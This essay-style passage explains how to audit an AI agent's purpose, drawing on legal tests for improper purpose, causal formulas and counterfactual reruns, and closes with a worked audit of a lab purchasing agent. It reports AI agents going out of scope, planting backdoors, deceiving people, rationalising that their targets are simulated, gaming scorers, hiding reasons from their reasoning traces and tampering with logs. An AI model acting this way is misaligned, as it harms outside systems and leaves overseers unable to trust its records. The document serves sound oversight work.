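Suppose the laboratory's agent orders gloves in 80 of 100 runs when its inbox contains a message about unspent money, and in 20 of 100 runs when somebody has removed the message. The probability of necessity is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, meaning that about three-quarters of the orders placed with the message present would not have happened without it.

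One assumption is that the tester removes the reason at random, so that the two sets of runs differ in nothing else. If the message was present only in July, the difference might come from the season. The other assumption is monotonicity, which means the reason never stops the agent from doing something it would otherwise have done. This could fail if the mention of leftover money sometimes led the agent to treat the message as suspicious and hold back an order. The formula would then give a minimum, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

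The result describes a group of runs and doesn't identify which of the 80 orders depended on the message, so it gives only a probability that the order under review did.

### Two reasons that were each enough

The formula fails when an agent has two reasons and either would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the shelf is full, and the agent orders more gloves both to use up the budget and to get a gift voucher from the supplier. The mandate forbids both purposes. The agent orders in every run where at least one of these reasons is present and in no run where both are absent.

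| Reasons present | Share of runs with an order |
|---|---|
| Unspent budget and voucher | 100% |
| Unspent budget only | 100% |
| Voucher only | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

An auditor who removes the unspent budget gets (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. Removing the voucher also gives 0. Neither reason was necessary, so a but-for test applied to each in turn would pass an order that had no proper purpose. Removing all the forbidden reasons together fixes this, giving (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, but only if the auditor has thought of all of them.

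If one of the two sufficient reasons is proper, as when the shelf is nearly empty, the result is easier to accept. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the agent lacked the forbidden purpose. The auditor would have to test the agent with a full shelf to find out.

### Intention as an outcome worth securing

One can ask what would happen if the agent were sure to get what it wanted anyway, instead of removing a reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this idea to define intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They imagine fixing some of an act's outcomes, so that those outcomes turn out the same whatever the agent does. The agent intended to affect those outcomes if another act would then be at least as good for the agent, and fixing only some of them would not have been enough to make it so.

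This deals with the voucher problem. Suppose using up the budget is worth 5 to the agent, the voucher is worth 3, and the effort of ordering subtracts 1. Ordering then scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The agent would still order if only the voucher were guaranteed, because waiting would score 3, or if only the spending were guaranteed, because waiting would score 5. It would wait only if both were guaranteed, because waiting would then score 8. The agent therefore intended both to use up the budget and to get the voucher.

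The definition also separates purposes from side effects. If the voucher were worth only 0.5, ordering would score 4.5. A guarantee that the money would be spent would then raise the score for waiting to 5, which alone would make waiting better. The voucher would be a side effect, like the advantage that Lord Sumption's director may enthusiastically welcome.

Nobody can look up these numbers in a language model, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) gives a related definition and shows how to apply it to trained systems, including language models, by observing their behaviour. For example, an auditor could tell the programming agent that its score is already final and see whether it keeps rerunning its tests. If it stops while the program's bug is still unexplained, that is evidence that it was rerunning them for the score. This works only if the agent believes the auditor,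 and a capable model may not.

### Which legal tests have a formal counterpart

Some of the courts' tests for mixed purposes translate fairly well, but others don't.

| Legal test | Nearest formal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | An "only for" rule, or a finding that the agent intended no unauthorised outcome | A log can prove a breach of an "only for" rule but can't prove compliance. |
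| Authorised purpose genuinely served | A log that fits the authorised purpose | The algorithm requires the best possible plan, while a court requires only a real need. |
| Dominant purpose | None | A log doesn't reveal how much each purpose weighed. |
| But-for | A probability of necessity above one half, if the standard of proof is probability | Separate tests can miss two bad reasons that were each enough. |
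| Material influence | A probability of necessity clearly above zero | It misses a purpose that influenced the agent without changing the result. |
| Shifting burden | None for the burden; the second step is a but-for test | Who has to prove something is not part of what a purpose is. |

The dominant-purpose test is harder to formalise than it looks. The usual way to model someone with several purposes is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results, and the main purpose could be the one with the largest weight. But many different weightings lead to the same glove order, so the order isn't enough to identify which one the agent used. The weights also depend on the units of each reward, and boxes of gloves and pounds left in a budget have no natural common unit. Lord Sumption's doubts about asking directors to rank their purposes apply here too.

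If material influence is measured by the probability of necessity, the question of influence and the exception for inevitable results become almost the same, and the material-influence test differs from the but-for test only in the maximum probability allowed. This is convenient for an auditor, but it misses some influence, because a judge can find that a purpose influenced a decision without changing the outcome. An auditor who wants to record such influence needs something closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

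### Purpose as a guide to writing rules

Tschantz and colleagues end the 2011 paper by doubting whether auditors should test purposes directly. Because ulterior motives are easy to deny, they suggest that purpose may work better as a guide for writing more practical rules, which the organisation then enforces. A hospital could ban doctors from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion before such a referral. The formal definition would still help judge whether such a rule serves its purpose.

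The 2012 paper applies this to a regional database of medical records that doctors may use only for treatment. A doctor might read the record of someone who could become a patient, or spend the time studying medicine, which helps all of his patients a little. Tschantz and colleagues ran their algorithm on simulated logs to find out when reading would be allowed. If the chance that a particular person would be the next patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record generally had to improve that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. At 1 in 100, the factor was about 97. Doctors can't do this calculation before opening a file, but a large hospital could turn it into a rule that they may read a record only if they have reason to think the person is much more likely than average to need care.

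With two patients in this small model's database, each estimate took less than five minutes on a laptop, but with three it took between 45 minutes and 12 hours. The programmers had not optimized the code for speed, and computers have improved since, but the number of states grows so quickly that a model of a whole hospital would need a different method.

The laboratory manager could similarly require her approval for any July order that exceeds three months' supply, or let unspent money carry over to the next year so that the agent has no expiring budget to use up. In legal terms, the approval rule replaces a question about improper purpose with an easier one about excess of power. The rule would occasionally delay a sensible bulk purchase, and an agent still trying to use up the budget could order in June, so the clause on prohibited purposes would still be needed for such orders.

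## Proving what an agent's purpose was

Suppose the laboratory manager suspects that her agent ordered gloves to use up the budget. Whichever definition of purpose she adopts, she needs evidence, and the agent's record of its reasons may list only the empty shelf. Judges have the same difficulty with officials, who rarely put a bad purpose in writing. Judges look at the reasons the official gave at the time, the papers behind the decision and how urgent the supposed need was, and sometimes they hear the official questioned. An auditor can do much the same with an AI agent, and can also run tests on it that a court couldn't run on an official.

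### Reasons given at the time

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC would not let them exchange these shares for shares in the new company, as other holders could, because it thought earlier court decisions forbade managers to profit this way. The US Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid this. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganisations justified the same order, but the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The Court would consider only the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based", and sent the case back.

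The SEC then issued the same order again, citing its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. Caputo takes the 1947 decision to mean that agencies must give their true reasons. Strictly, the rule only governs when a reason is given. It stops lawyers from inventing one in court, but an agency can still choose a respectable reason rather than its true one before it acts.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which meets the timing requirement, but this reasoning may omit the reason that made the difference. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, but it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's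 reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model in six settings where a flaw let it earn a high score with wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now very old, and answering a quiz is not much like a long run with tools, but the problem remained in 2026. Anthropic first explained the attacks on real systems by saying that its models believed the systems were simulated. When it withdrew that explanation, it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

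One of its experiments shows why. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to publishing a malicious software package, adding technical signs that the systems it could reach were real. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11% without the signs. It acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without them. If the model had been acting because it believed in the simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its actions as well as its stated reasoning. The model stopped using its original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

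An agent's recorded reasoning is more useful as evidence when it contains something that discredits the agent. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. In 42% of the cases it found, the model reasoned roughly that the tests would not check. When such reasoning accompanies a broken rule, it is good evidence of purpose, much like Mr Miller's email in *Eclairs* about preventing shareholders from voting. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that the purpose was proper.

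### The citizenship question

An American court normally reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the government relied on statements it had prepared for the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court dismissed them as after-the-fact rationalisations. The Court also said that if officials made formal findings at the time, a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning those officials about their thinking.

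*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which judges did look further. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data in December 2017, saying it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau's experts had advised against the question because they thought that it would discourage some households with non-citizens from replying, and that existing government records would supply better data at lower cost. Eighteen states sued, along with several cities and campaign groups. Some of them could lose seats in Congress and federal money if the census undercounted their residents.

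The original record supported Ross's account. Then, in June 2018, the government added a short memorandum in which Ross said that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office in early 2017, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record, and the government added more than 12,000 pages. The judge also let the challengers question officials under oath, but the Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross. After a trial, the judge found that the voting-rights reason was a pretext.

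The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, went through the sequence of events:

- Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time connected it with voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale".
- The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act.
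- The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General.
- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government ran out of time, and the 2020 census did not include the question.

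The Court rejected Ross's decision because the only reason he gave did not explain what he had done. It did not decide what his real purpose was. A different majority, also led by Roberts, held that the choice was reasonable on the evidence, since Ross could weigh his experts' advice and reject it. Roberts also accepted that officials often arrive with a policy in mind and then look for legal support, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because there may also be unstated ones.

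An auditor can use the same approach. Suppose the laboratory's trace shows that the agent read a message about unspent money, searched for something that costs about £900, and only then opened the stock list. Its recorded reason is that gloves were running low. The manager can reject that reason because it came last, without proving the agent's actual purpose. But she needs a trace that goes back far enough. The revealing documents in the census case dated from months before the official request, and a file containing only the final statement of reasons would have omitted them.

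Justice Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He said that a judge inclined to distrust the administration could arrange the facts to look like a conspiracy. The same danger exists with AI agents, because a long trace contains thousands of facts to choose from. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing down what would count as a mismatch before reading the trace.

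### How pressing the need was

The directors in *Howard Smith* said they had issued shares because the company needed capital. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the Privy Council's judgment, thought that a court could assess such a need objectively. If the need was real but not urgent, the court might doubt the directors' claim that they had acted only to meet it, particularly if their action was "unusual or even extreme".

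If the laboratory had enough gloves on 24 July to last until October, restocking is a poor explanation for a £900 order. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it can't show whether the agent had a hidden purpose or made a mistake, such as misreading the stock list.

A court has to stop there, but an auditor can change the supposed reason and see whether the agent behaves differently. In a counterfactual rerun, researchers copy an agent's transcript up to a chosen point, alter one thing and let the model continue, often with another model simulating the outside systems. They repeat this many times and count how often the agent still takes the action. Anthropic did this with its internal research model. The model rarely backed off when rerun from the point where it had recognised a real company. When the researchers replaced the company with a fictitious one, the model never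 backed off, so its rare restraint seems to have depended on evidence that the company was real.

The same experiment showed that merely interfering with the transcript can change what an agent does. The researchers also wrote the first words of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always backed off when these words stated that the situation was real, and never did when they stated that it was simulated. But even a neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. An auditor who deletes the message about unspent money should therefore also try deleting an unrelated message of similar length, and compare the effects.

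Starting halfway through a run also causes a problem, because the agent's earlier steps influence what it does next. If it has spent an hour looking for things to buy, it may well buy something whether or not the message is there. Starting from the beginning avoids this but takes longer, and the run may never reach the same situation.

### Agents that suspect a test

A capable model may notice that a rerun is a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its package, and gave several models a task they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a backdoor, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

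In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it reasoned as if the whole environment were simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people and companies for bots or actors. The newer models acted harmfully only when they reasoned that the environment was a simulation. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that plants a backdoor in what it correctly takes for a simulation might not do so in a real company, or it might conclude that an environment is simulated whenever that conclusion is convenient.

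Here the model seems to have behaved worse when it suspected a test, the opposite of what people usually worry about, so an auditor can't assume that the true rate of misconduct is higher than the measured one. Anthropic puts most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which also makes sense when testing for purpose. If the laboratory is equally artificial for both sets of glove orders, the difference between them is better evidence about the role of the unspent budget than either rate alone. The comparison could still mislead if the edit itself reveals the test to the agent.

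### Questioning the agent

Cross-examination of the directors was central in *Eclairs*, but judges are more reluctant to let lawyers question public officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to testify about how he reached a decision on market charges. English judicial review mostly relies on written statements, so in the pensions case Mr Justice McCombe had to infer what he could from the government witnesses' omissions.

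An auditor doesn't need to spare an AI agent's dignity or time, and can stop a copy of the run at any point, insert a question and collect a hundred answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Just after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package, then rose to about 30% near the end of the run. An auditor who asked only at the time of publication might have concluded that the model had never suspected it could be affecting real systems.

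The answers also depended on the audience. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally, and 27% when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it claimed certainty instead in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most. Lawyers value such contradictions because the two answers can't both be honest. The contradiction shows that the witness is unreliable, but not which answer is true.

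Leading questions are as risky with models as with people. When researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away evidence and asked if this was biased, it conceded the point at least partly every time, and fully 60% of the time. These concessions are weak evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its questioner might concede anything. The model's actions were better evidence. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

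### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity, which has no equivalent in court. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity briefly in ordinary English. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. A second tool, which detects activity typical of particular words, found traces of "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% against 8.2%).

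This doesn't prove that the model knew, because the first tool can make things up and some of its descriptions have an innocent reading. When Mythos 5 told the researchers that its actions were harmless, the tool repeatedly found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the replies, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and it would be unsafe to cancel even a glove order based on it. An outside auditor usually can't collect it, because the developer controls access to the model's internals.

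Anthropic says it trusts recorded reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the longest experience of interpreting them. This ranking seems wrong for proving purpose. Both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and Anthropic withdrew its first conclusion largely because of the other tests. Reruns deserve more weight if they include a proper comparison.

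### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let in three outside researchers for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. One question they had to answer was why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

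The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and they could talk to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question or rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore had to rely mostly on written records, much as a court does when its main witness has died but left many letters.

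An AI classifier went through the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it detected.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scorer or learn how it worked | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
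| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the system they had been set to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

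The circumstances support this. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, and many were convinced that nobody could solve their tasks by the permitted method. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI was running no such check. They therefore had little need for answers and, as they saw it, a pressing need to learn about the scorer. Lord Wilberforce made the same kind of comparison. Some of the agents' reasoning was also as frank as any email in *Eclairs*. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

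METR calls its answers preliminary, and it had no time to check the classifications in the table carefully. It found the two leading motives hard to separate, since an agent might want other agents' records either for the solutions or for clues about scoring. With six days to read a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had no obvious alternative to leaving most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents involved. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

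Agents had tampered with the log in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that it showed false results or a command different from the one that ran. The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could have missed better-hidden ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that training may have taught them not to expect a scorer to read it. If so, their reasoning was good evidence because they did not expect it to be used against them, and it may become less reliable once agents learn that auditors rely on it.

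The main finding is credible for the agents as a group, because the reasoning, the messages and the circumstances all support it. It would be much harder to say why any one of the 700 agents joined. Outsiders also can't check the finding themselves, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

### Who has to prove it

Courts presume that officials act properly. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the US Supreme Court said that this presumption of regularity holds unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. English law likewise leaves the challenger to prove an improper purpose. One reason for the presumption is that even routine decisions could otherwise lead to trials, and another is that officials already answer to superiors and can lose their careers. But in *Padfield*, Lord Pearce said that if the facts all pointed towards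 one decision and the minister gave no reason for making another, a court could infer that he had no good reason.

An AI agent has no career to lose, and after the tampering that METR found, it would be rash to presume that even an agent's log is accurate. The practical argument still holds, because the laboratory can't investigate every box of gloves. The manager should therefore accept routine orders until something specific raises a doubt, such as a gap in the trace or a large purchase in the last week of July. Once there is such a doubt, the burden of proof in a dispute with an outsider should move to the agent's operator, as it moved to the school board in *Mt. Healthy*, because the operator has the trace and can arrange reruns.

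An operator might also earn a presumption in its favour. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes this for government agencies that use AI, in a paper that first appeared in February 2026 and that he has since revised. Before relying on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases, an agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the administrative record. It would cover:

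- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its output;
- where its data comes from;
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people;
- how testers have tried to make it fail, and what they found;
- how the agency monitors it;
- what explanations it can give for a decision, and their known weaknesses;
- every change to the system, and the reason for it;
- which officials are responsible for it;
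- what the supplier's contract lets the agency and its auditors see.

If the agency kept the Dossier properly and an independent auditor confirmed it, courts would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

Caputo rejects a simpler rule, under which agencies would explain each AI decision in words. He thinks it would encourage the rationalisations that *Chenery* was meant to prevent, and would prove only that the agency "can tell a good story". Where a system does produce explanations, he wants agencies to check any evidence they cite against the record. He also wants agencies to test the claimed reasons against how the system behaves in similar cases, which is close to a counterfactual rerun.

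The Dossier is better at showing that a system is generally sound than at showing why it did something. Even if it established that the laboratory's agent orders sensibly 98% of the time, the glove order could be among the other 2%. To prove a purpose, an auditor also needs the trace of the particular run. The Dossier's list of changes helps because rerunning an updated model may reveal nothing about the version that placed the order. Caputo accepts that his plan fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the systems, since the Dossier would then only add paperwork. For a laboratory with one purchasing agent, a two-page Dossier would probably be enough.

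### What an auditor can learn that a court can't

In his earlier paper, Caputo suggested that people may come to have a better understanding of why AI systems act than of why officials do. This is already plausible for some questions. An auditor can rerun an AI agent's decision two hundred times in an afternoon without whatever may have prompted it, and see whether the agent still makes the same choice. No judge could test in this way whether Wilbur Ross would still have wanted the citizenship question without whatever first interested him in citizenship in February 2017. If the auditor questions a fresh copy of the agent, that copy also can't have coordinated its story with colleagues.

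However, judges have some advantages over people investigating an agent. Ross's staff wrote their emails to get something done, and many of them remembered what had happened and could testify about it under oath. People also have long experience of how other people lie. An agent may act on reasons other than the ones it states, even when it isn't hiding anything, and researchers have had only a few years to learn the signs. Paper files survive when an official retires, but investigators can't rerun an agent once its developer withdraws the model, as METR found. An organisation that gives an agent serious powers should therefore ask its supplier how long the exact version will remain available for testing.

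Different kinds of evidence will sometimes conflict. Suppose the agent's reasoning before the glove order discusses only the stock level, but the agent orders gloves much less often when the auditor reruns the task without the message about unspent money, and removing an unrelated message makes no difference. The manager should rely on the reruns to judge what the agent tends to respond to, and change the agent or its mandate. It is less certain that the unspent money also prompted the order of 24 July. If the trace shows that the agent read the message just before it started shopping, and the shelf was still half full, she can reasonably find that it did. If the shelf was nearly empty, she should probably let the order stand.

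## Auditing an agent's decision and acting on the result

An auditor who reads an agent's trace before choosing a test may pick the test that gives the answer she already wants. If she first considers the trouble of cancelling an order, she may decide nothing was wrong with it. An audit should therefore follow a fixed sequence.

1. Fix the rules. Before opening the trace, the auditor writes down which decision she is auditing, which version of the mandate applied, which test she will use for mixed purposes and what evidence would satisfy it.
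2. Secure the records. She collects the trace and any record of the same events that someone else kept, and asks the supplier to keep the exact version of the agent available for reruns.
3. Test for excess of power. She compares the act with the mandate. If the mandate doesn't cover the act, she can go straight to step 6, because a good purpose would not save it.
4. List the possible purposes, both authorised and unauthorised. The trace, the circumstances and whatever the agent is scored on all suggest candidates.
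5. Test the purposes. She reruns the agent with each one removed, compares the results with the other evidence and applies the test she chose in step 1.
6. Choose a remedy.

The last step is separate because, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Bradbury* (2025), whether a mistake makes a decision unlawful and whether a court should then withhold a remedy are "analytically distinct" questions. A Welsh national park authority had resolved to allow two farm developments before it had the finished assessments of their effect on the River Wye, and the first judge had not kept the two questions apart. The authority also argued that its planning director had made the missing decision himself, because he had power to "sign-off and comply with" assessments. That argument belongs to step 3, and it failed because approving an assessment isn't the same as approving the development.

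### Claims that records can settle

For steps 1 to 3, an auditor can borrow a practice from accountants, who accept a job only after checking that suitable criteria exist and that they can get the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts this to claims about agents. A claim is auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim like "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

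Their main example is a firm that states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as a claim about every email with an attachment that the firm's agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a permission beforehand, naming the recipient and the attachment. There are three possible verdicts:

- Contradicted, if the records establish that even one of these emails broke the policy.
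- Supported, if the records capture every such email and each one complied.
- Undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Support is much harder to reach than contradiction, and Zhao and colleagues identify three conditions for it. The first is coverage, which in practice usually means that someone other than the agent must record every relevant action. If the agent's log is the only record, it looks the same whether the agent sent three emails or sent four and left one out. The claim could be true in one case and false in the other, so no reliable rule could classify it as supported. In the example, the firm's mail gateway provides the other record, because all external email must pass through it.

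Authorisation must also be bound to an action's arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. The agent in the example sent a document to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the log of the server that issues permissions contained no permission for it. If that log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. Only the agent's own interface had recorded the click, and the click didn't show which recipient or document the user had approved. Similarly, a laboratory manager who approves "the glove order" hasn't approved £6,200 worth of gloves from a particular supplier unless the record of her approval includes the supplier and the amount.

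The remaining condition, completeness, requires the log to have an entry for every action. Firms often protect a log's integrity with digital signatures or with hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. These help show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that none are missing. In the example, the agent's signed log passes every check but lists only three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account.

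The fourth email is undecidable because a person might have sent it from the same account. Another email is undecidable because the firm lost the server's records for it in a storage migration. An auditor who reported that email as a breach would be assuming that the agent lacked permission just because the records are missing. Zhao and colleagues treat the loss of the records as a separate fault in record-keeping.

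An operator could benefit from bad records under this verdict, since one that loses enough logs would never have a claim contradicted. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty. In a dispute with an outsider, the operator should bear it, because it could have kept better records. In a routine internal audit, it makes more sense to fix the logging than to cancel every order with a gap in its file.

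Few agents meet these conditions in practice. The harness, the software that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually also writes the trace. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the record's hash chain passed verification every time. SWE-agent, a widely used harness they left unmodified, omitted some of the model's tool calls from the record in 19 of 28 runs.

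Even careful reading misses many altered records. In 74% to 91% of runs, three AI models that read the records could name the fault the agent had been working on. But the model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones caught only 49% of the altered ones. When Dai and colleagues instead had a program compare each record with a log kept outside the harness, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The laboratory can do something similar by matching the agent's trace against the university's purchasing system.

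Zhao and colleagues made up their example for teaching and haven't tested the method. Their proofs also assume that an agent's log may omit actions but never includes ones that didn't happen, which is optimistic given the log tampering that METR found. A more basic limit is that records of this kind can establish whether an act was permitted but not what its purpose was, so an auditor needs other evidence for steps 4 and 5.

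### A worked audit with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The laboratory is running out of pipette tips, and two approved suppliers offer the same tips with the same delivery date. Supplier A charges £800 and confirms orders the next morning. Supplier B charges £896, 12% more, but confirms at once. The agent's developer scores it on how quickly it closes each task, and a purchase closes when the supplier confirms. The agent orders from B and records that stock was low.

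The manager writes down that she is auditing the choice of supplier, not the decision to restock. She will use the but-for test, with probability as the standard of proof, because the order is routine. The purchasing system and B's confirmation both match the trace. B is an approved supplier, tips are laboratory supplies and the £896 total is below the agent's £5,000 limit, so the agent had the power to place the order.

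She then lists the possible purposes. Restocking is authorised. The mandate doesn't list raising a speed score as a prohibited purpose, but it requires the agent to use its powers to keep the laboratory stocked at the lowest total cost, and a higher score serves neither aim. She also has to rule out the innocent explanation that a quick confirmation saves staff time, which is part of total cost. Nobody has to chase A's orders, so the extra £96 bought nothing the laboratory could use.

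Next, she has to choose where to start the reruns. An agent usually doesn't decide on a harmful action in the same step that carries it out (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). She could ask an AI model to find the step where the agent made the decision, but Shah reports that the best models find it only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. If she reran the whole task, later steps might diverge for reasons unrelated to her change (*Beyond Skill Evolution*, 2026). She therefore keeps the agent's steps up to where it opened the stock list, before it had looked at any supplier, and changes only what it can see from then on.

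She also takes two precautions from *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures. Before changing anything, she replays the recorded steps and checks that the simulated systems return identical results. She includes unchanged reruns for comparison, because the original run is only one sample of what the agent might have done. She does 200 reruns in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent chose B | Share |
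|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 164 of 200 | 82% |
| Speed score removed | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| Need for stock removed (the shelf is full) | 24 of 200 | 12% |

Removing the speed score cut the share by 82 − 31 = 51 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.043,

so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 43 to 59 points. Chance alone is a very unlikely explanation.

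The probabilities of necessity, calculated with Pearl's formula, are

- speed score: (0.82 − 0.31) / 0.82 ≈ 0.62;
- need for stock: (0.82 − 0.12) / 0.82 ≈ 0.85.

The two figures add up to more than 1 because an order can depend on both reasons. Without the need for tips, the agent would usually have bought nothing from B, and without the score it would often have bought from A. If both figures are right, at least 0.62 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.47 of the orders from B depended on both reasons.

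The order fails the but-for test because the probability that it depended on the speed score is 0.62, and the 95% interval (about 0.53 to 0.70) is entirely above one half. It also fails the material-influence test because a 51-point change is a real influence and the agent was far from certain to choose B anyway.

The order might pass the dominant-purpose test. The laboratory needed tips, and removing that need reduced orders from B more than removing the score did, so a reviewer could reasonably find that the main purpose was restocking. The two probabilities don't prove this, because they measure how often each reason was needed, not how much weight the agent gave it. The answer also depends on how the reviewer describes the decision. Restocking may be the main reason the agent bought tips, but it doesn't explain why the agent bought them from B, because A's tips would have filled the shelf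 just as well. The manager avoided this argument by recording at the start that she was auditing the choice of supplier.

### What the reruns leave open

The reruns can't show whether this order was among the 62 in every 100 that depended on the speed score. If the trace shows that the agent compared the suppliers' confirmation times just before choosing, the manager can be more confident that this order did depend on it. If the agent never looked at those times, she should consider whether something else determined the choice.

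The agent still chose B in 31% of runs without the score, and the reruns don't show why. The agent might assume that faster is better, or favour B for a reason the manager hasn't thought of. If it had a second unauthorised reason, such as a gift from B, that was often enough by itself to make it choose B, the figure for the speed score would be too low.

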